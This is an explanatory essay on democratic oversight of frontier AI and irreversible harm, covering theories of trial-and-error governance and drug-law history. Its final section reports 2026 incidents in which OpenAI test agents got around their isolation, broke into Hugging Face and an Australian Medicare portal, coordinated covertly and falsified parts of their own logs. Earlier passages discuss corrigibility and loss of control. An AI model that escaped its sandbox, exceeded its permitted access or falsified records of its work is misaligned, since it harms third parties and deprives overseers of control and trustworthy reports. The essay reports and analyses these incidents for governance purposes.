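# Democratic oversight of frontier AI when mistakes cannot be undone

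## What is democratic oversight of frontier AI, and why is irreversible harm a problem for it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, and the work of building them. A handful of companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. To make a new system, a company runs a learning procedure over vast amounts of text and other data, on many thousands of specialised chips, often for months. This produces a model, which is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system responds. The company can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access to the model, or publish them for anyone to download. Customers increasingly use models as agents, which carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, with little supervision.

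Democratic oversight of frontier AI is the power of citizens, directly or through elected and accountable bodies, to authorise, inspect, stop and revise what developers do. Democracies have mostly governed new technology by trial and error, allowing an activity, observing the harm and then correcting the rules. This approach works less well for frontier AI because no later law could repair some of the harms that people fear from it, and a few of those harms would leave nobody able to make laws.

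### Four powers, and who holds them now

Authorising means deciding in advance whether a company may train or release a system, much as a medicines regulator decides whether a drug may go on sale. Inspecting means seeing what the company sees, including test results, incident records and the system itself. Stopping means halting a training run or taking a system out of use against the company's wishes. Revising means changing an earlier decision, or the rule behind it, because the decision went wrong or because a new majority disagrees with the old one.

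A public body can hold one of these powers without the rest. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while this can still change the outcome. They do not count the ability to warn, audit or publish a report as control. They write that outsiders can do those things at most laboratories today but cannot stop anything.

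In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that independent evaluators would get permanent, "employee-like" access to the company's models. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he compared such an evaluator to a food inspector. A food inspector can usually close the kitchen, but the evaluators would only be able to inspect. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that no laboratory has yet said who outside the company could halt anything.

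Democratic oversight requires both the legal authority to stop an AI system and the technical means to do it. A minister may have the power to order a shutdown that no engineer can carry out, or an engineer may be able to shut the system down without being allowed to. Both the authority and the means must be in place well before a model is released. By then the company has already made perhaps hundreds of smaller decisions about what to train, which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor, and a public that can authorise only the release gets its say after those decisions have been made.

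People often use "democratising AI" to mean something other than democratic oversight. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates four aims that go by that name: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of the profits, and public influence over how all of this happens. Only the last is oversight in the sense used here, and it can conflict with the others, because a public that governs AI may well decide that fewer people should have access to some of it.

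In the United States, where the companies named above or their parent firms are based, the company itself mostly decides whether to train or release a frontier system. As of November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. A year later, the position in Washington had changed only a little. The heads of the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal and external safety audits, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on what a binding law should contain. Many states have passed their own measures.

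In an interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Amodei told Anderson Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. The interview aired in November 2025 (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*), but when the clip recirculated on social media at the end of November 2026, some commentators thought it was new.

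The exchange shows a lack of authorisation, but Amodei does not think the state should simply take over. He told CBS News in September 2026 that it had "always been very strange" for a private company to build this technology, but also that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He would prefer some form of joint governance by several elected governments. Whether or not one accepts his proposal, the definition of democratic oversight should account for the risk of government abuse. An agency that can authorise, inspect and stop does not provide democratic oversight unless it answers to voters.

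### Catastrophic harm and irreversible harm

Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of systems that a society depends on. Harm of any size is irreversible if a society could not undo it through any sacrifice it could bear. People often confuse the two, but either can occur without the other. In the table below, only the leak is a real event.

| | Society can repair it | Society cannot repair it |
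|---|---|---|
| **Not catastrophic** | A faulty update makes a chatbot give wrong tax advice; the company withdraws it and compensates users | The weights of Meta's model LLaMA leak in 2023, and nobody can recall the copies |
| **Catastrophic** | An AI-assisted attack shuts down a country's payment systems for weeks, until engineers restore them | A pathogen designed with AI kills a tenth of humanity |

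The table's two categories overlap. People would probably die while the payment systems were down, and those deaths could not be undone. A society that had lost a tenth of its members could still recover as a society. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's population, and European civilisation did not collapse. Existential risk is narrower than either category. It means a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future prospects.

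The public may still be able to learn from an irreversible harm and vote afterwards. *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (Andrae, 2017), a German study of what reversibility means for democracy, distinguishes revisable decisions from reversible ones. A decision is revisable if a later majority can change the rule, and reversible if somebody can also undo its consequences. Parliament can therefore repeal a law without undoing any of the law's effects.

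Andrae also distinguishes strict from de facto irreversibility. His standard example of strict irreversibility is nuclear power. A country can switch to other sources of energy, but it must still store its radioactive waste for about ten thousand years. A decision is de facto irreversible when a society could reverse it, but the burden would be so great that the choice is only formal. He thinks this kind matters more in practice, and gives currency reforms and the move from planned to market economies as examples. Both kinds fall under the definition of irreversible harm above, because that definition depends on what a society could bear.

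### How an AI error becomes irreversible

In the simplest case, a mistake is irreversible because the damage it causes is permanent. If an AI system helps someone start a pandemic, the deaths cannot be undone, even if the developer withdraws the system the same afternoon. The same is true of deaths in wars, so this problem is not unique to AI.

Copied weights are a more unusual problem, because a legislature can forbid the possession of a file but cannot find every copy. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that there is also no company left in which to place a supervisor. Seger and colleagues recount that Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA case by case, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and that within a week the weights were on a public file-sharing network. They also describe how Google withheld the code for a technique that imitates artistic styles, because of possible misuse,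 and one person rebuilt it from the published paper in eleven days. How much this matters depends on what the model can do, and the LLaMA leak, though permanent, was not a catastrophe.

Economic dependence develops more slowly, and is a case of Andrae's de facto irreversibility. If hospitals, banks and ministries rebuild their work around a system and let go of the staff who could do without it, the legislature keeps the right to switch the system off, but using that right becomes harder every year. Investment adds to the difficulty. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it committed for years ahead. Governments have a stake too, since Trump regards the industry as an engine of the American stock market, according to AP. In an essay quoted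 in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei warned that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain it at all. None of this makes withdrawal impossible, since societies have abandoned expensive systems before. The estimate also covers only commitments of capital, which are weaker evidence of dependence than a measure of how far anyone relies on the product.

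The last way is loss of control, which has two forms. In the first, humans as a whole can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. A system that accepts correction is called corrigible. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains why corrigibility is hard to secure in a superintelligence, a still hypothetical AI that would far exceed human ability across most intellectual fields. Such a system would have to accept constraints that it could overcome. It might do so because it really values accepting them, but engineers do not yet know how to make a system hold the values they intend. Its design might make escape impossible however capable it is, but nobody has demonstrated such a design at that level. A system that simply lacked the ability to escape would not be the kind at issue here. The paper leaves open the possibility that a capable system might reason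 its way to accepting correction because human trust is worth keeping.

In the other form, the public loses control to a group of people. A company or a government might use AI to watch, persuade or outmanoeuvre everyone else, so that elections can no longer remove anyone from power. Because the AI in this case already does exactly what its owners want, making it more obedient would not help and could make matters worse.

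### The argument, and who disputes it

The political scientist Adam Przeworski wrote in 1991 that "the essential feature of democracy is that nothing is decided definitively". Andrae starts from this much-quoted sentence and argues that it is meaningful only if later majorities can both change decisions and undo their consequences.

1. Citizens can accept democratic decisions that they oppose partly because a later majority can correct them.
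2. Correction requires people who survive the error, know what happened and still hold the power to act.
3. Some errors in building or releasing frontier AI could remove the survivors, the knowledge or the power.
4. For those errors, therefore, the prospect of later correction gives citizens no reason to accept the decision. Any such reason must already exist when the developer acts.

The argument covers fewer cases than it may seem to. A leak of model weights would leave people, knowledge and parliaments in place, and would remove only the means to enforce one kind of law. Extinction would leave no survivors to correct the mistake, while loss of control would take away people's power to correct it. Deep economic dependence would weaken that power without abolishing it. Knowledge can also fail, as it did in a 2026 incident at OpenAI when agents under test falsified the logs of their own activity.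 The word "could" in the third premise leaves the probability open, and the conclusion is not that anyone should ban anything.

One argument is that democratic decisions are acceptable partly because they can be corrected. Yet democracies do put some things beyond correction. Germany's constitution protects certain principles from amendment by any majority, and European leaders have called the euro irreversible with evident pride. Defenders of free markets make a different objection. An opinion piece in Townhall, a conservative American site, grants that democracy is good because it lets people consent to power and remove it when it fails, but denies that technology is a matter for this kind of consent. No one elected Amodei or Altman, and on this view no one should have, because they answer to customers, competitors, and a government that regulates the effects of what they build. This reply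 works as long as those effects leave a market and a government able to respond, so much of the disagreement depends on what AI errors could do.

Others doubt that the public itself must hold the power to correct mistakes. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, which assumes that companies and their auditors can find and fix their own errors. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, answered in December 2026 that technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues would make the requirement stricter, because they consider authority and information useless if they come too late to change course.

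The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI errors could cause irreversible harm. When Anthropic reported a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI in November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people who wanted "regulatory capture" (rules that favour the firms they are meant to restrain) were frightening the public with dubious studies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares trying to build superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position between the two. He told CBS News that the probability of something bad is very low if developers build "in the right way" and very high if they do not. These are informed judgements rather than measurements.

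People who accept every premise still disagree about what should happen before the developer acts. Amodei wants testing, outside evaluators and federal regulation. He rejects a complete ban because it would forgo medical cures and because other countries, some of them authoritarian, would build the technology anyway. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a newsletter essay from November 2026, objects that for a technology as transformative as Amodei believes AI to be, a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build it at all. It argues that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else.

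## How do democracies learn from mistakes, and what does that require?

A democracy can correct a mistake by replacing the people who made it or by changing the decision. The philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientists Charles Lindblom and Aaron Wildavsky each argued that correcting mistakes after they happen is usually a better way to govern than trying to get everything right beforehand. Each also made assumptions about how bad a mistake could be.

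### Three arguments for learning from error

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper thought that political philosophers had spent too long asking who should rule. Any ruler may turn out to be bad or incompetent, so Popper asked how citizens could limit the damage and remove such a government without bloodshed. He took the same approach to policy. A piecemeal reformer picks an urgent evil, such as unemployment, and changes one institution to reduce it, perhaps by setting up an insurance scheme. If the scheme fails, the damage is modest and the next government can adjust the scheme. A reformer who rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint changes so much at once that nobody can tell which change had which effect. He also needs great power, and people who fear him will not tell him what is going wrong.

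Lindblom reached a similar view by watching officials at work. In his 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, he argued that nobody has the information or time to follow the textbook method of ranking all the goals, listing every option and calculating every consequence. Instead, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy, pick one, and expect to return to the problem. Because the steps are small, officials can roughly predict their effects and quickly repair a bad one. Nobody has to consider everything a policy affects, because each affected group watches its own interests and complains when a policy neglects them. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, note that Lindblom's decision makers need not even know that they are correcting errors. The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that muddling through works only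 while present policy is broadly satisfactory and the problems stay much the same.

Wildavsky (1979) put the argument most bluntly in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated 1 April, four days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. He wrote that opponents of nuclear power wanted to replace trial and error with a rule of no trials without guarantees against error. Under that rule, he argued, nobody could do anything new, and the steam engine would never have survived. First models are rarely reliable, and they become safer because people use them, find the faults and fix them. With fewer trials, more errors stay uncorrected. Guarding against every conceivable harm also uses up resources that a society will need for harms it did not foresee.

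In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky contrasted resilience, the ability to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur, with anticipation, which tries to prevent them. Short (1990), reviewing the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reports that Wildavsky preferred resilience unless people could both predict the danger well and know what to do about it. Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, also in the book, holds that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks and some of them fail. For example, firms go bankrupt and the economy adapts.

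This rule works only if a failure stays in the part of the system where it began. Short calls this condition critical, because in large, tightly connected systems one failure can set off others. He also objects that scientific study and public monitoring revealed many hazards, and that this work required governments to anticipate more than Wildavsky liked. Wildavsky also counted total benefits and harms, which is little comfort to people harmed by someone else's trial and error.

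Wildavsky never rejected anticipation altogether. In his letter he wanted protection against the most likely or most dangerous harms. A year earlier, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had said that a society that sees its situation as so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". This is hard to reconcile with the later rule about prediction and knowledge. If a danger is both unrecoverable and hard to predict, the essay supports anticipation, while the book supports resilience. The essay seems more convincing here, since resilience requires a society that is still able to respond.

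### The learning loop: a drug disaster and a law

All three arguments depend on a sequence of events. A harm occurs, somebody notices it, and investigators trace it to a cause. A majority then wants something done, public authorities adopt a remedy, and people check whether it works. American drug law offers an unusually clear example.

In 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors already gave as tablets and powder against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, made 240 gallons, and began shipping it in September as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It did not test whether the mixture was safe, and the 1906 federal drug law did not require it to. Diethylene glycol destroys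 the kidneys, and more than a hundred people died, about a third of them children.

In October, doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the solvent as the poison. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent almost its entire field force to trace the shipments to pharmacies and patients. They recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, according to Carol Ballentine's 1981 history of the case in the agency's magazine. The FDA had no power to seize a drug for being poisonous, so it relied on its power to seize drugs with misleading labels. The word "elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called its product a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to act.

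Bills to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. The deaths helped one pass, and President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. From then on, a manufacturer had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. This is a pre-emptive rule, a legal duty that applies before any harm has occurred. Congress learned from experience that it should not rely on trial and error alone for new drugs.

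Finding out whether the 1938 law was adequate took much longer. Under that law, an application to sell a drug took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already causing severe birth defects in other countries, though doctors had not yet made the connection. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. Meanwhile, the company had given pills to more than a thousand doctors as an "investigational" drug. In 1962 Congress required that the FDA approve a drug before it could be sold, that companies prove the drug worked, and that patients in trials give their consent.

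In Andrae's terms, Congress could revise the rule but not reverse the harm. This process of learning from mistakes worked because the doctors, the inspectors and Congress could still act after a hundred deaths, terrible as they were.

### What each step needs

Someone must be able to notice the harm and must gain by reporting it. The elixir killed within days or weeks, and the doctors who saw the deaths knew whom to tell. Morone and Woodhouse describe a similar case with pesticides. In the 1870s, beekeepers complained that the new sprays were killing their bees. Orchard owners listened because they needed the bees for pollination. Entomologists put netting around a tree and its bees and sprayed it as usual, and many of the bees died. By the 1890s, advisers were telling farmers to wait until the blossom was over before spraying. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five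 years to accumulate.

Information can also reach the right office and get lost there. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had a similar problem that could have caused grave harm but did not. The regulator could have learned from this near miss, but it receives thousands of reports of minor faults every year, and the one about Davis-Besse apparently got lost among them.

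Tracing a harm is easiest when only one thing has changed. Patients had taken sulfanilamide tablets safely, so investigators suspected the liquid form. If a city puts more police on the streets and crime falls, the cause is harder to identify because it could be the police, the economy or the weather. Investigators sometimes learn from a wrong answer. In 1925, newspapers wrongly blamed spray residues on fruit for an epidemic around Philadelphia and southern New Jersey, but inspectors then found apples with very high residues.

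A majority may not act on a harm even when everyone understands it. After arsenic on American apples poisoned a British family in 1925, British newspapers published nearly a thousand articles, editorials and cartoons, and the British government threatened an embargo. American shippers then limited the arsenic on exported fruit. Fruit sold in the United States improved more slowly because farmers had a strong lobby in Congress. Britain could close its market to American growers, which gave it more influence over them than many American consumers had.

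Next, a public authority needs the power to act, and users need something to replace what it takes away. The FDA barely had the power, but patients could go back to tablets. Finally, people need enough experience to tell whether the remedy works, and rare disasters provide too little of it. In the early 1980s, American nuclear regulators proposed a safety goal which implied that an accident killing a hundred people should happen no more than once in a million years of operating one reactor. A hundred reactors that met this goal would have at most one such accident every ten thousand years, on average. No regulator can wait that long to find out whether reactors meet the goal. Engineers can instead estimate the risk from the probabilities of the separate faults that might lead to an accident, but they may miss a sequence of faults or underestimate human error.

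Morone and Woodhouse reduce all this to two conditions. The effects of errors must be "bearably mild", and people must get understandable information about those effects fairly soon. These conditions describe which problems suit trial and error, but they leave out politics. American consumers still had to wait even though the apple growers' errors were mild enough and the evidence was clear.

### Why the loop can come too late

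Collecting evidence takes time, and a technology keeps developing and spreading in the meantime. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can easily correct, because they will often be wrong.

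Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, thinks the dilemma is real but that Collingridge's starkest version of it has proved false. Rich democracies have brought many technological risks under control since the 1970s. Parson asks what these successes had in common and finds three kinds of risk for which the dilemma is milder.

In the most common kind of case, the technology may be new but it does harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, emits gases that chemists already understand. Regulation still arrives late. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before cleaning them up, and people who want controls often lose at first. But their case becomes easier to win as the pollution grows and cleaner methods improve. Parson counts this as success only if the environment can tolerate the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible change.

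The worst accidents in nuclear power and civil aviation are rare and have complicated causes. But a limited number of skilled organisations run these systems, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle. Engineers and regulators can therefore build in several layers of protection without knowing exactly which will matter, though some of that protection may be wasted.

The last of the milder cases is dangerous scientific research. Physicists have had to consider whether a new particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. Knowledge about such a risk is about as poor as it could be, but public bodies pay for much of the research, the scientists know one another, and a funder can order a temporary halt. Parson admits that the expert assessments in these cases may have been more ritual than real test, and that humanity may have taken a dangerous step and been lucky.

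He finds the dilemma harsher in three other situations:

- **Scientists discover a new way of causing harm.** Manufacturers had long been using chlorofluorocarbons, gases found in spray cans and refrigerators, before chemists in the 1970s showed how they could destroy the ozone layer. Honest scientific doubt then mixes with the arguments of companies that have something to lose.
- **The harm depends mostly on how people respond.** Smartphones affect road safety because drivers look at them. A regulator would have to control behaviour, which is harder to monitor and raises questions of liberty.
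- **Nobody can say quite where the technology begins and ends.** One name covers many activities with different risks, so a rule may catch harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. Parson puts artificial intelligence in this group, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

For these harder cases, he recommends acting earlier and on weaker evidence, with rules that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn. He concedes that this would move some power from democratic bodies to technical experts.

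### Why had there been no catastrophe?

Morone and Woodhouse had asked a similar question almost thirty years earlier. Americans had lived for decades with nuclear reactors and tens of thousands of industrial chemicals, and critics had predicted disaster. Why had none occurred in the United States? One of the authors began the work extremely pessimistic, and the other was hardly an optimist. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, damage to the ozone layer, global warming and recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. They expected to find that regulators had bungled, and found "a surprisingly intelligent process" made up of five strategies:

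1. **Protect against the worst outcome first.** Regulators can ban an activity, limit it, or contain its effects, as a reactor's containment building is meant to do.
2. **Err on the side of caution.** Engineers designed early reactors to withstand the worst accident they thought credible, although milder ones were much more likely.
3. **Test deliberately.** In the early 1950s, researchers let the water in small experimental reactors boil to see whether the reactors would become unstable. They did not.
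4. **Learn from experience.** After Three Mile Island, regulators changed the rules on operator training, control panels and emergency procedures.
5. **Set priorities.** Nobody can examine sixty thousand chemicals at once, so officials start with those that people use most or that resemble known causes of cancer.

These strategies are meant to make trial and error possible where it would otherwise be too dangerous. If an error could be disastrous, regulators first contain it and then allow trials. If results will arrive too late, they can try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did to get enriched uranium quickly for the first atomic bombs. As evidence comes in, they relax or tighten the precautions. On this account, recombinant DNA research came closest to the ideal.

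The strategies work best for risks that regulators can contain and test. Regulators can't contain the atmosphere or run realistic tests on it, so governments had to rely on scientists' predictions about ozone and global warming. The study found that no country had yet done anything about warming beyond research.

Luck could explain much of the record, and the paper says it explains part. If civilian technology carried a 2 per cent chance of a national catastrophe every year, a country would still have about a 45 per cent chance of getting through forty years without one. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would be 13 per cent. Forty years without a catastrophe therefore cannot show that anyone was managing the risk well.

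Better evidence comes from what happened when things went wrong. At Three Mile Island, designers, managers and operators all made serious errors, yet the accident exposed people living within fifty miles to an average of less than 1 per cent of their normal yearly background radiation. In 1984, a chain of errors at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, led to a gas leak that killed at least two thousand people. The cooling unit was off, the water pumps were too weak and the equipment for burning escaping gas was out for repair. This suggests that protective layers matter, although two accidents at very different plants cannot show how much. The American company Union Carbide owned the Bhopal plant, and the disaster falls outside the record only because the record is limited to catastrophes in the United States.

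The history of ozone depletion gives more support to the view that luck prevented disaster. One analysis suggested that the damage might turn out somewhat smaller than scientists had first feared, but in 1985 British researchers had reported a deep seasonal hole over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, concluded in his 1995 Nobel lecture that humanity had been extremely lucky. He said industry could have developed similar products based on bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. That would have caused a catastrophic hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

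The record also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The book concerns threats that could kill thousands of people a year. Coal pollution meets that standard, since Parson cites an estimate that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in 2004. These people died one at a time from common illnesses, with no single event that anyone could identify as the disaster. Tighter controls had brought the estimate down to 13,200 by 2010, so the process of learning from mistakes was working, but slowly.

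### A checklist for any technology

The table restates these conditions as questions, with the 1937 elixir and nuclear reactors as examples. Where the answer is "no", containment, testing or a slower release may supply what is missing, so a "no" does not by itself justify a ban. The first question matters most because all the others depend on it.

| Question | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Nuclear reactors |
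|---|---|---|
| Could society bear the worst single error and still respond? | Yes | Yes, but a region could suffer for decades if the protections fail |
| Would the harm show soon, to someone with a reason to report it? | Yes, to doctors within weeks | A meltdown would; the cancers would take years |
| Could investigators find the cause? | Yes, one ingredient | Usually for the accident, but not for any one person's cancer |
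| Could those harmed, or their allies, win a majority? | Yes, after five years of stalled bills | Yes, though often only after an accident |
| Could an authority withdraw the technology, and could users manage without it? | Yes, thanks to a labelling rule and the tablets | Yes, at a high cost where the power supply depends on it |
| Would there be enough experience to check the remedy? | Yes, companies keep introducing new drugs | For small faults, but not for the worst accidents |
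| Could all this happen before the technology had spread too far to change? | Yes, there were only 240 gallons | Only in part, because each plant runs for decades |

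## Does frontier AI leave room to learn from mistakes?

In June and July 2026, software agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of two other organisations. Neither break-in did grave harm, as far as anyone has found, so both were near misses. The dates of events are unusually well recorded, which shows where people learned quickly and where the process stalled.

### Two break-ins

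In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full ability. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were looking for help with the test, and no human had told them to break in.

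METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

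In the other break-in, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian government website, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and the Australian government called the impact minor.

The table counts the days from the start of each break-in. Most of the Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report, but the date Hugging Face cut the agents off comes from a blogger, Dubach. The Medicare dates are in Australian time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

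| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI finds that its agents were involved | 20 July (day 9) | By 12 August (day 54) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July (day 9) | 10 September (day 83) |
| Victim closes the way in | 13 July (day 2) | 15 September (day 88) |
| The public learns of it | 16 July, from Hugging Face, which did not know who was responsible (day 5); 21 July, from OpenAI (day 10) | 24 September, from the prime minister (day 97) |
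| OpenAI responds | Stops the model on 25 July (day 14); announces a training pause on 18 August (day 38) | Apologises to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October (day 109) |
| Public authorities respond | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI by 26 August (day 46) | A taskforce on 24 September (day 97); a law planned for 2027 |

### Noticing the harm and reporting it

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own but could not tell whose agents had carried it out. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI worked out that the attackers were probably its own agents.

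Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the breach. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it might not have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Only OpenAI, the company responsible, saw the breach, whereas the doctors who saw patients die in 1937 had no connection with the company that made the elixir.

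Even OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search its old records. The search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has used the results to notify more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. A regulator would need both the records and the computing power to repeat the search.

OpenAI then waited about four weeks before emailing Services Australia. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and now thought it "better to inform, even with partial information". The email went to a public mailbox, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. The government added to the delay. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and the public five days after that. In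 the meantime, Services Australia's head of cybersecurity told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings inside the company. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. The agents' activity then knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI's repair happened to wipe the message board. The company restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built another. The managers handling the repair did not know what the first team had seen in May, much as the report on the Davis-Besse reactor got lost before Three Mile Island.

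Some of this has improved. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. When another of its agents hacked a New South Wales government system in the autumn, the company told the state within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is a large improvement on 83 days. Australia is considering making such reports compulsory, and OpenAI says it would welcome the rule.

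### Finding the cause

Investigators learned a good deal about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways the company had not meant to allow. It thinks this may have contributed to the attack.

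These findings are specific enough to act on. For example, OpenAI says it has started rewarding agents for reporting that a task is broken.

An outside investigator's findings depend on what the company lets the investigator see. METR's team had six days at OpenAI. The company chose which dates the team could examine and could remove non-public information from the published report. OpenAI's own response to the incident was out of scope. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it says the report notes anything important that the company removed. But METR also writes that it was aware of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

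The records were imperfect. They included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes as it works. METR had more than a thousand of these transcripts, each extremely long, so it had to give much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only on a small scale.

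According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. It now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data. A reader commenting on METR's report online went further, proposing that companies be legally required to admit investigators after serious incidents, as airlines are after a crash.

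### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has changed course several times since July, which is the best evidence that a developer can correct its mistakes. Its first pause was a two-week halt to one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety.

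The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had other agents attack its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that these agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave the models some outside connection. METR and Redwood found several more. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access, and explained the decision in a blog post about three weeks later.

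Also in September, OpenAI found a fault in a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra, before release and cancelled its October launch because of it. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including on honesty. OpenAI said that the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what it had done.

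OpenAI itself chose the tests, judged the results and decided when it was safe to go on. On 17 November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before its rival Anthropic was due to join the stock market, and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. The people who judged the model ready worked for a company that had a great deal to gain from releasing it, though this does not prove that OpenAI released it too early.

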